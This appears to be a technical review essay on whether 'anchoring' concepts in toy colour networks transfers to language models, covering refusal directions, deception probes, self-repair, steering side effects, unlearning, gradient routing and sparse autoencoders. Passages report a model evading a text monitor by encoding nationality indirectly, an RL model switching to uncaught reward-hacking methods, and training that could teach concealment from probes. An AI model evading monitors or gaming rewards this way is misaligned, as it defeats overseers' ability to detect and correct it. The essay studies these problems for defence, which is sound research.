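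This fits poorly with the square law, which assumes that the output changes roughly in proportion to the movement. In Llama, a small movement away from Monday changes almost nothing, but a slightly larger one can change the answer. Partially suppressing a concept might therefore look harmless in tests but have a sudden effect when the suppression is slightly stronger.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim acknowledge that the result may be specific to weekdays. There are only seven weekdays, and part of the step-like pattern came from the words for the days themselves. They leave concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, for later work. Sycophancy, Fraser's likely target, comes in degrees and is probably more like colour than like weekdays, but it may not vary as smoothly inside a model.

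### Categories inside categories

An experimenter who moves from colour to language will encounter families of concepts, such as dogs and spaniels. Modell and colleagues describe these families as sets of values whose distances follow a tree, and cite 2024 work by Park and colleagues that found tree-like arrangements in language models. Zhang and colleagues found that the word families they examined in Pythia-160m also fitted a pattern of shared parent directions. These findings are evidence about where concepts lie, but they don't show what happens when someone deletes one.

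The arithmetic of suppression suggests a difficulty that cannot arise with red. Suppose that "dog" has the direction p and "spaniel" has p + 0.5c, where c is the spaniel's own part, at a right angle to p and also of length 1. The cosine similarity between the two concepts is

1 / √(1 + 0.5²) = 0.89,

so suppressing either one removes 0.89² = 80% of the other.

This is what someone deleting dogs would want, because a model that has lost dogs should lose spaniels too. But it is a serious problem when deleting spaniels, because the model also loses most of its concept of a dog. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which damage is wanted. In this example, suppressing c solves the problem by leaving dogs alone and turning a spaniel into an unspecified dog.

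An anchor for spaniels would have to attract only c, not the whole of p + 0.5c. Repelling all the other dogs might achieve this, as repulsion kept the other colours away from red's axis. The colour results don't indicate whether it would work, but this is easy to test on synthetic families before trying it on text.

### Bad behaviours in the same place

The colour project grew out of emergent misalignment, the finding by Betley and colleagues in 2025 that training a language model to write insecure code also brought out malicious advice and hostility. This shows that the behaviours are connected, but not that they are close together in latent space. They might point in similar directions, in which case one anchor could collect them. Or they might lie at right angles but depend on some earlier part of the network that the training altered, in which case an anchor for malicious advice would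 miss the hostility.

The 11 refusal directions in Joad and colleagues' study fell into two broad groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for requests that the model could not fulfil or that lacked information. Directions for related behaviours were closer to each other, as the colour project had supposed, but they were far from identical, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6.

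Suppose, to simplify, that all 11 directions had a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5 with one another. Suppressing one would remove 25% of each of the others. Their average has a cosine similarity with each of them of

(1 + 10 × 0.5) / √(11 + 110 × 0.5) = 6 / √66 = 0.74,

so suppressing the average would remove 0.74² = 55% of every one. This is in line with what Joad and colleagues found when they built a direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds of prompt, which suppressed refusal much more broadly than the safety direction had.

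The practical lesson for anchoring is to draw the labels from as many forms of the behaviour as possible. Even then, the average would leave nearly half of each behaviour's reading in place. An anchor might do better because it acts during training, when it can pull the behaviours closer together. This is the project's central hope, and it cannot be tested with refusal directions found after ordinary training.

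Adding a direction can also have broader effects than removing one. All 11 refusal directions could increase refusal in general, but removing the safety direction left other kinds of refusal in place. Training a model on insecure code pushes it towards bad behaviour, which is more like adding a direction than removing one. Emergent misalignment could follow the same pattern, so that adding one direction brings out many bad behaviours but removing it does not eliminate them all.

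### How well each property matches

| Property | Geometry in language models | What interventions found | Match with the colour toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between colours follows a known formula | Hues in roughly the right order, but distances match poorly | None of the colour studies intervened | Weak |
| A concept has a direction | An effective refusal direction in each of 13 chat models, with other refusal directions overlapping it | Adding a direction works broadly, but removing it leaves some refusals | Strong for the operation, partial for complete removal |
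| Circular concepts form a circle | Days and months in calendar order | Moving a day or month changes the answer, but Llama does the sum with decimal addition | Strong for the shape, partial for its use |
| Intermediate values lie in between | The gaps between weekdays are mostly empty | The output changes in steps when steering starts early in the network | Weak for weekdays, unknown for continuous concepts |
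| Categories contain other categories | Tree-like arrangements and shared parent directions | The studies of these arrangements did not test deletion | No counterpart in colour |
| Related behaviours lie together | Refusals fall into groups, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 | A direction drawn from many kinds of refusal removes more than a direction from one kind | Moderate for refusal, indirect for emergent misalignment |

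## Where the analogy with language models is likely to fail

Redness can be defined by a formula, and a colour autoencoder must pass all its information about redness through four or five numbers. Neither is true of deception in a language model. Sharkey and colleagues warn that studying only small toy models can encourage methods that fail in more realistic settings. Some differences that could cause such failures are easy to build into a better toy model, but others are not.

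### Labels without a formula

In the colour experiments, one formula set how often each colour got a label, and another set the intended damage to each colour. Fraser and Wielopolski acknowledge that labels in language are subjective and that similarity depends on context. This matters a lot for deception, the final target in Fraser's first plan.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples of deception that they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. To tell which, one would have to see what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical. A language model's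 false statement can also be either an attempt to mislead or a learned response.

Many experiments get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional scenario, so it is unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone or playing a role. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so that a false answer is a mistake rather than a deception. Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds, such as labelling falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, and expect them to help but to run into similar difficulties.

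The choice of definition has a large effect in practice. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes to tell whether a model had been instructed to be honest or deceptive. The wording of the two instructions explained about 71% of the variation in how well the probes detected deception elsewhere, while the choice of training facts explained only 2.5%. They measured detection by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Probes trained with the standard instructions averaged 0.69 over ten datasets, and those trained with the best single replacement averaged 0.72. Picking the best type of deception for each dataset raised the average to 0.80, but this figure is biased upward because they chose using the same data they scored. On one set of lies told under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.37, worse than guessing.

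A probe can also score well without detecting lying. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a control that applied probes to responses containing no claim, and therefore no lie. The probes still distinguished which instruction the model had received. An anchor trained on labels taken from the instructions might attract the representation of the instruction to lie without moving the representation of lying.

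Measuring the result also requires judgement. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) used one language model to rate the deceptiveness of another. On a sample of 120 responses, the judge agreed with a human 85% of the time about fabrication and 82% about omission. Suppose a judge is wrong 15% of the time in each direction. An intervention that reduced deception from 100% to 0% would then seem to reduce it from 85% to 15%, and a side effect of one or two percentage points would be very hard to detect. In the colour network, by contrast, an increase in error of 0.001 was easy to measure.

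A toy could be used to test the effect of bad labels by labelling bright colours instead of red ones, training the anchor on those labels, and using the true formula to measure the anchor's error. This would be a harder test than the random labels used so far, which rarely fell on colours unlike red. But it would not show whether deception is one concept or several, because a toy's designer decides in advance whether its target is one concept.

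### One concept, several directions

Even with perfect labels, a concept may have different representations in different contexts. Luikham compared instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B with deception that occurred when the prompt only described a situation in which deceiving someone would be useful. The directions for the two kinds had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with 0.01 for unrelated directions.

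Suppressing one direction would therefore remove only 0.52² = 27% of the other for fabrication, and 19% for omission. This is a problem for labelling, because instructed deception is much easier to collect than the spontaneous kind that matters in real use. An anchor trained on instructed examples might leave most spontaneous deception in place, unless training brought the two directions closer together.

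The steering results were better than this arithmetic suggests. On a scale from 0 to 100, subtracting the direction for instructed omission lowered spontaneous omission from 50 to 17, almost as much as subtracting the direction taken from spontaneous examples, which lowered it to 14. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. When the prompt told the model to fabricate, subtracting the instructed direction lowered the score from 93 to 7, but subtracting the spontaneous one lowered it only to 38. Luikham subtracted a fixed amount, which can push a representation past zero, whereas suppression stops at zero, so these results may overstate what suppression would achieve.

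Luikham also found that directions taken from the last token of the prompt were best for steering the model's deception, even though a probe for spontaneous deception was right only 53% of the time at that token, barely better than guessing. A developer who placed an anchor wherever a probe worked best might therefore choose the wrong token.

Smaller changes in context can matter too. When Braun and colleagues made steering vectors from the same examples in different prompt formats, the vectors had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* lists context-dependent geometry as one possible reason steering fails.

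This is probably the easiest difference to add to a toy, and Fraser's model with separate representations for colour names and hex codes already has a version of it. An experimenter could go further by starting each equation with a marker that changes which colour each name stands for, so that the same token means red in one context and green in another. They could then anchor red with labels from the first context only, remove it, and test in the second context.

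Such a toy would also be suitable for testing a remedy that *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* proposes but calls speculative. The developer reserves more dimensions than the concept seems to need, rather than a single direction, and lets the network use any number of them. The developer would not know exactly where the concept was, but would have less space to search later.

### Ways round a missing part

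The decoder in a colour autoencoder receives only the latent vector, so it cannot recover what an intervention removes from it. In a transformer, attention may already have copied the information to another token. Later layers can also compensate for the removal, which researchers call self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter language model. They gave it factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. They then measured how much every other layer raised or lowered the score of the model's original answer. In their examples, a later attention layer raised the score more than before. Some of the small networks in late layers normally lower the leading answer's score, and these now lowered it less.

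For attention layers in the middle of the model, the two responses together offset about 70% of the drop in the answer's score. If a layer contributed 10 points to the score, removing it would lower the score by only about 3. An experimenter who judged the layer by that drop would badly underestimate its contribution. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot explain the model's backups.

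In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect when they replaced the output of single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The effect appeared in several model families and on ordinary text, but it varied from token to token and sometimes more than made up for the loss.

They traced part of it, possibly 30%, to the step that rescales the residual stream before the model produces its output. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, and the rescaling then enlarges whatever is left. If S is the scaling factor before the removal and S′ the factor after it, then

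change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in the head's own contribution.

Suppose the correct answer has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. This is less than half the expected drop of 0.5, even though no other component has responded.

The colour autoencoder also rescales what is left after weight ablation, but the result is an unpredictable colour. In a language model, several components often promote the same answer, so scaling up what is left helps to restore that answer. Fraser's colour transformer rescales every state, so it may also show this kind of repair.

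Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it mostly does. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the signal from these neurons, the team turned it down in steps. The strength λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they give the opposite signal. A later component's contribution to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

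contribution = constant + γλ.

Suppose a component has a constant of 0.5 and γ = −1.5. In the normal model it contributes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so it opposes the verdict. When the signal is removed, it contributes 0.5. The component follows the same rule in both cases, but someone who compared only the two contributions might think it had switched on to compensate for the missing signal.

Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at strengths in between, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. The team had picked components associated with words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of negative slopes may differ among other components. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the repair they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate.

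The size of γ was related to how well the weights of the two components lined up, which can be calculated without running the model. An experimenter can use this relationship to roughly rank the components likely to respond to a removal, but not to predict how much of the answer will remain.

Backups also seem to be specific to what they back up. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that after three attention heads were removed, the response of the remaining heads identified known backups with an AUC of about 0.94. Removing other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, gave an AUC of only 0.40. Damaging a network at random is therefore a poor way to find out whether it has a backup for a particular concept.

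A language model has one more way to recover from an intervention, because it reads the text it has already written. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B away from the topic of a question. In 3.8% of cases, the model interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic while the steering was still active. Zeroing 26 directions from a sparse autoencoder reduced the model's repeated attempts at an answer by 25%. These recoveries are rare, but a test that looked only at the first few words of each answer would miss them.

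Fraser's four-layer transformer is deep enough to test some of this. An experimenter could train in a backup representation of red by randomly switching off the anchored dimension during part of training, so that the network had to learn to represent red elsewhere too. They could then suppress red at the anchor and see whether the usual checks revealed the second copy. If the checks missed a deliberately created copy, they would be little use on a language model.

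### The same change, different results

In the colour experiments, suppression results varied mainly with the random start of training, and even the worst of 60 networks scored 0.88 for selectivity. In a single language model, the results can vary greatly from one prompt to the next.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering vectors on two chat models with 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. In several sets, the vector pushed the model away from the intended answer on almost half of the questions. Some of the variation came from irrelevant details. For example, a vector could work better when the intended answer was B than when it was A, even though the team had balanced the letters in the examples used to make it.

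Braun and colleagues found much the same in 2025. On 36 sets of questions, steering moved about a third of all samples the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets. Steering worked best when the examples in a set pointed in similar directions and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. Anchoring is supposed to create this kind of agreement during training, so it might make steering more reliable, but Fraser has not yet tried it on language.

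*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failures into four types. The most common type made up 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the task. In these cases, the prompt's representation pointed away from the steering direction, which the paper takes to mean that the model does not encode the concept for that prompt. But the model could also be encoding the concept in a different direction, as Luikham's results suggest. The remedy would then be to find that direction.

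Steering can also seem to work for reasons unrelated to the chosen direction. In Luikham's experiment, subtracting the instructed direction turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers. Subtracting random directions of the same size did so 35% of the time, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the model.

Language models differ most sharply from the colour networks in how well similarity predicts side effects. In the best anchored colour network, a formula for similarity accounted for 99% of the variation in damage from suppression. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues steered three language models towards about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness, and scored the effects on a list of 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect. The cosine similarity between two behaviours'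 directions explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best of five other similarity measures explained 23%.

Cosine similarity could not have predicted the side effects much better, because it is symmetric, while the side effects depend on which of the two traits is steered. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. When both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

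The two experiments differ in ways that favour the colour experiment. Ong and colleagues added directions instead of removing them, and they scored written behaviour, which depends on many more layers of calculation than the colour decoder has. An experimenter can still use geometry to measure how far an intervention moves a representation in a language model, but that distance is only weakly related to what the model then does.

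However, a single pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the side effects. Ong and colleagues also estimated how each direction would change through the later layers, and used probes to read the result. Without steering the model, they correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease for 68% to 78% of the major side effects they flagged.

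*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) includes an intervention much closer to Fraser's, the removal of the refusal direction. Interventions on refusal changed scores on questions of everyday morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. These are the largest changes across many combinations of model and method, so they are not typical, but they show why a developer has to test abilities that seem unrelated to the target.

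A toy model with one task cannot reproduce side effects on other tasks, only on other colours. Fraser plans to have the transformer check equations as well as complete them, which would add a second task. Further tasks could include naming the lighter of two colours. If similarity predicted side effects between colours but not between tasks, that would suggest the prediction fails in the later layers, where the tasks diverge.

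### What further training brings back

Weight ablation stops a colour network from reproducing red but leaves most of the network intact. In the larger autoencoder, it zeroes 21 of the 408 weights and biases: the 10 weights and one bias that produce the anchored number, and the 10 weights that multiply it in the next layer. The earlier layers that calculated redness are unchanged.

Further training on reconstruction alone would not revive the deleted dimension. Updates to the weights that write to it are proportional to the weights that read from it, and vice versa, so neither set can change when both are zero. But training could still lead the other four dimensions to represent red, and anyone with access to the weights could make the deleted dimension trainable again by setting its weights to small random values.

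Fraser and Wielopolski warn that ablation may leave traces that help someone recover what it removed. A deleted colour's representation can be unusually short before the network divides it by its length. Take two made-up encoder outputs, (4, 3, 0, 0) for an orange and (5, 0.03, −0.04, 0) for an almost pure red. Deleting the first number leaves the orange with a length of 3 and the red with a length of 0.05, so someone could identify the missing colour by its short vector. A well-organised latent space might make such traces easier to find. Fraser and Wielopolski leave open whether this would matter in practice.

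Language models are known to regain knowledge that has been removed from them. Most removal methods, known as unlearning, train the model further so that it no longer gives the unwanted answers. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which deliberate retraining brought back more than 88% of the knowledge. The paper adds that ordinary training on an unrelated task can accidentally undo unlearning.

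In general, later training restores more of the removed material when the two are more closely related. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark that varies how much the later training data overlaps with the removed material, found some recovery with all of its harmless data and more where the overlap was greater. Similar syntax may matter as well as similar subject matter, since *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as the overlooked cause of this recovery. If so, a developer can't assume that later training is safe just because it covers a different subject.

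*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports that language models can quickly recover knowledge that unlearning methods appeared to remove. Most methods reduced accuracy on the removed material to below 0.4, where guessing would give about 0.35. After one pass of training on similar but different material, accuracy was usually above 0.45, and after five it was around 0.5. The paper concludes that these methods had masked the knowledge rather than erased it. Its own method, which projects representations, kept accuracy below 0.4 throughout.

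Further training does not always restore removed facts. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that a method called JensUn kept accuracy on the removed facts at 3% after further training, whether or not the new data was related to them. In a harder test, the model was retrained on two of the five removed topics. Accuracy on the other three was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000, so the result can depend on how long the test runs. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that preparing for later training during the removal also helped, across six later tasks.

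A model that resists all further training would be of little use. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) points out that preserving a model's existing abilities does not show that it can learn new ones without relearning the removed knowledge. Deleting a reserved dimension might do well on this test because it leaves the other weights free to change, but that freedom would also allow the model to relearn the concept.

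Colour would be a good domain for measuring how easily a network relearns a deleted concept. The experimenter could delete red, continue training with a few red examples, and count the steps until red returned, then give the same examples to a network trained from the start without any reds. If the first network learned red faster than the second, the deletion had left behind something useful for relearning it. This test needs no new toy domain, and it would be more informative about permanent removal than another measurement of the error just after deletion.

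### Whether training teaches concealment

The most serious objection to anchoring is that training on a network's internal representations might teach the network to hide them. Suppose a developer builds a probe for deception and penalises a model whenever the probe detects any. Training can reduce the penalty either by making the model less deceptive or by moving the deception to a direction that the probe does not read. In the second case, the model still deceives but the probe no longer detects it, and the developer cannot tell from the probe which case has occurred.

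Smith and colleagues discuss a similar effect of training on a model's written output. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which conveyed the information without triggering the monitor. This is only indirect evidence about anchoring, because the monitor checked text, not representations. But it shows that penalising one way of expressing information can lead a model to express it in another way.

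*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* argues that anchoring never penalises a network for having a concept, and Fraser expects the anchor to help the network learn it. Suppression and deletion happen after training, so the network cannot adapt to them.

Moving a labelled example away from the anchor also increases the loss, whereas hiding the information in the loan case reduced it. This argument is weaker when the network has room for a second copy of the concept, or when early repulsion pushes the concept out of its own dimension.

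Fraser's reply also depends on training being over when the intervention begins. Developers often continue to train a language model after its initial training. If they did so with the concept suppressed, and the concept was useful for the new task, representing it in another way would improve the model's results. The task would then create pressure to bypass the anchor, even though the anchor penalty never had. A developer could avoid this by intervening only after all training had finished, but would have to check the model again after every later update.

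A colour network could show how strongly training pushes a network to move a suppressed concept elsewhere. One could train it with an anchor for red, suppress red there, and then keep training it to reproduce every colour with the suppression still on. Copying red into other parts of the representation would lower the reconstruction error, and the experimenter could watch the copy form. Repeating the test with a penalty for any red at the anchor would show how much a direct penalty speeds up the move.

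Neither test would use a network that understands its situation. Smith and colleagues note that the loan model's behaviour might be a deliberate plan to fool the monitor or just a learned habit of describing some nationalities more harshly, and they think a habit is more likely. A colour network can develop an equivalent habit, because adjusting the weights to reduce an error is enough to produce one. But it has no information about its developers or their plans, so it cannot show what a language model would do if the model could work out that its developers intended to remove one of its concepts.

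## What happened to methods that moved from toy domains to larger models

Anchoring has not yet been used in language models, but other methods that began in toy domains have. Gradient routing, the method most similar to anchoring, started with handwritten digits and now works in models with billions of parameters. Sparse autoencoders did fairly well on board games, but much simpler methods did better at steering language models. Invariant risk minimisation solved a toy problem in which colour was misleading, but when tested on photographs it had no clear advantage over ordinary training.

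### Gradient routing

Normally, each training example can change every weight that helped to process it. Gradient routing limits the weight updates from an example to a chosen part of the network.

Take a made-up neuron that reads x = 2 through a weight w = 0.5. Its activation is a = 1, and it passes on u × a, where u = 0.3. Suppose the loss would fall by 1 for every unit that u × a rises, which makes the gradient at that point −1. Training then works backwards:

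gradient for u = −1 × a = −1,

signal reaching a = −1 × u = −0.3,

gradient for w = −0.3 × x = −0.6.

Training would raise both weights, since it moves each one against its gradient. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply the signal reaching a by a number called a mask, which they can set separately for each example. A mask of 1 leaves the signal unchanged. With a mask of 0, this example doesn't change w, but the neuron still computes a = 1 and passes it on. A negative mask makes training lower w instead of raising it, and in one experiment they used masks as low as −0.75.

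To store a topic in a few reserved neurons, a developer sets the mask to 0 on the other neurons whenever the training text is about that topic. After training, the developer deletes the reserved neurons.

The toy test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder that compressed each image into 32 numbers, and routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of those numbers and 5 to 9 to the second half. To check the split, they trained an extra decoder to redraw every digit from the second half alone. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 on the digits 5 to 9 and 0.32 on the digits 0 to 4, which it redrew as nearly the same blur.

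The split depended heavily on a penalty that kept the 32 numbers small. Without the penalty, and with a separate main decoder for each group of digits, the extra decoder redrew both groups about equally well. Even without routing, the penalty produced much of the split when the autoencoder trained only on the digits 5 to 9. Cloud and colleagues call the separation "unnatural" because an encoding learned from some digits is usually good enough to redraw the others.

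Language was easier in this respect. The experiment closest to anchoring used a transformer with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next word was "California", Cloud and colleagues masked every dimension of the residual stream except the first, in 13 of the 20 layers. After training, the output words most closely aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, although they had applied the masking only for "California". They could make the model write about California by adding to the value of that dimension.

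They also tested removal on a 28-million-parameter model they trained on children's stories. They added 64 neurons to each of five layers, routed words typical of stories about trees and forests to them, and deleted them after training. A control model without routing performed almost as well after they deleted its extra neurons, so this test isolated the effect of routing better than the digit experiment had.

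Data filtering, the obvious alternative, leaves the unwanted stories out of training. Its removal survived retraining best when every tree story was labelled. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

The largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the reserved neurons initially raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on virology texts (by 1.69). A short round of training on ordinary text repaired most of this damage. After a further attempt to reteach virology from two examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before on virology and 0.03 higher on ordinary text. This larger effect on virology was real, but it depended on the retraining on ordinary text.

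### Stricter masks and larger models

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changed the earlier mask, which had two problems. In the example above, a mask of 0 at a stops the update to w but not to u, because the gradient for u does not pass through a. A passage about the unwanted topic can therefore still change weights outside the reserved part. The mask also cuts off the signal to earlier layers, including any reserved neurons there.

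Selective gradient masking calculates every gradient as usual, then discards those for weights outside the reserved part. It also trains the network to work without that part.

| Label on the passage | During the calculation | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted topic | The whole network runs | Only the reserved ones |
| Other topics | The reserved weights are zero | All the others |
| None | The whole network runs | All of them |

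The method in the middle row should reduce the kind of damage that deletion did to performance on ordinary text in the virology test, because the network has already been trained without the reserved weights.

Shilov and colleagues began with another toy model, which had 64 million parameters and was trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They aimed to remove its knowledge of Spanish, and deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Among models with 8 to 64 million parameters, this leakage was smaller in the larger ones.

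Cloud and colleagues had suggested a mechanism for this, which they call absorption. Training on labelled passages first builds useful features in the reserved weights. The model then also uses those features on unlabelled passages about the same topic, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct. In the Spanish test, training on unlabelled Spanish mainly changed the reserved weights, as this explanation predicts.

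The team then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At any given level of general knowledge, the model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method also reduced general knowledge by an amount equivalent to 5% to 6% of the training compute. To test whether the biology knowledge was really gone, the team retrained the model on biology until it matched an ordinary model. This took 350 steps, the same as after strict filtering, compared with 50 after a standard unlearning method.

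In 2026, two teams applied routing to much larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used a separate removable module for each of four topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They scored each model by the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same loss, so a lower score on a removed topic is better. For a model with 800 million parameters, trained with half the labels missing, routing scored 0.60 on the removed topics and filtering scored 0.85. With every label present, the two scored about the same.

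A score of 0.60 can still reflect good removal, because a model learns something about almost any topic from general text. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, a model trained without any stories on one topic still scored 0.65 on it. Removal became more complete as Roland and colleagues increased model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though they trained only one model of each type at the two largest sizes.

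The other team applied routing to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Their 2024 toy version used an agent with 273,000 parameters on a five-by-five grid. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a language model with 8 billion parameters that could earn rewards by cheating on arithmetic puzzles. Their monitor recognised only one way of cheating. When they penalised the attempts it caught, the model learned to cheat in another way on about 26% of attempts. When they instead routed the caught attempts to a removable part of the model and then deleted that part, cheating almost disappeared. Their exploratory tests found only weak signs of absorption, so it is still unclear why the method works.

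The digit experiment left out nearly everything that later made routing useful. All its labels were correct, nobody tried to reteach the removed digits, and the network had no general ability that the deletion could harm. The experiment did show that masks can control where a network stores something, and this has held up in every larger test. But those tests mostly measured how well models predict text, and they used topics such as Wikipedia biology as stand-ins for dangerous ones, so they don't establish that routing would remove a dangerous ability from a leading model.

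### How routing differs from anchoring

Routing and anchoring both use imperfect labels to put a concept in a known place during training. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* describes them as differing mainly in mechanism, because routing restricts which weights an example can change, while anchoring adds penalties on the representations.

Suppose a labelled red has the representation (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0). The anchor penalty pushes the first number towards 1 and can change any weight in the encoder to do so. Routing would let the reconstruction error change only the weights that produce that number, without pushing the number in any particular direction. Training would determine how the number is used.

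This gives routing an advantage in a network with room for a second copy of the concept. With strict routing, weights outside the reserved part cannot learn the concept from a labelled passage, whereas with an anchor they can. Unlabelled passages can create a second copy under either method, although absorption may limit this under routing.

Anchoring's advantage, as Fraser claims, is that a developer can check beforehand how far a removal will move each input. In the virology test, by contrast, Cloud and colleagues learned how much the deletion hurt performance on ordinary text only after making it. A developer could also combine the two methods, since masks and penalties do not conflict in principle.

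### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders had some early success at recovering features researchers had planted in synthetic data, but later tests showed that they mix up correlated features. Board games are closer to language than synthetic data is, and the experimenter still knows what is on every square.

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), Karvonen, Wright and colleagues trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on each of two transformers. One transformer had learned to predict moves from 16 million human chess games, and the other from 20 million random Othello games. The researchers scored the autoencoders in two ways. For coverage, they found the single direction that best detected each fact about the board, such as a knight on f3, and averaged the F1 scores. For board reconstruction, they let several directions contribute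 to each fact, provided that each was right at least 95% of the time when active.

| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, untrained transformer | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Sparse autoencoder, trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained transformer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

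The large gap between coverage and reconstruction probably means that the autoencoders split single facts across several directions. Suppose one direction is active only when there is a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4, and 40% of the positions with a knight on f3 also have a pawn on e4. Whenever the direction is active, there is a knight on f3, but it misses the other 60% of those positions, so its F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.4 / (1 + 0.4) = 0.57. If other directions cover the remaining positions, together they can still reconstruct the square perfectly.

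Suppressing the best direction for the knight would therefore fail to remove the concept in most positions. In the toy domain, linear probes had already done better than sparse autoencoders on every score, despite being much simpler. The comparison is not quite fair, because probes need labels and sparse autoencoders don't, but it did show that the autoencoders were missing information that the network had.

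Karvonen and colleagues measured only how well the directions found by sparse autoencoders describe the board. They list whether those directions are useful for other purposes as an open question, so their board-game test gave no basis for predicting how well sparse autoencoders would steer a model.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both uses on Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. For each test, they took 500 concepts from published descriptions of what particular autoencoder directions represent. Another language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

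For detection, each method had to identify which passages in a new set contained the concept. Some of the passages used a related word in a different sense. For steering, each method had to bring the concept into the model's answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, or 0 if any of them is 0. For example, an answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5.

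| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
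| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference between averages, which researchers also use to find refusal directions, beat the sparse autoencoders at both tasks. It needs only one subtraction per concept, while the autoencoders require a large training run.

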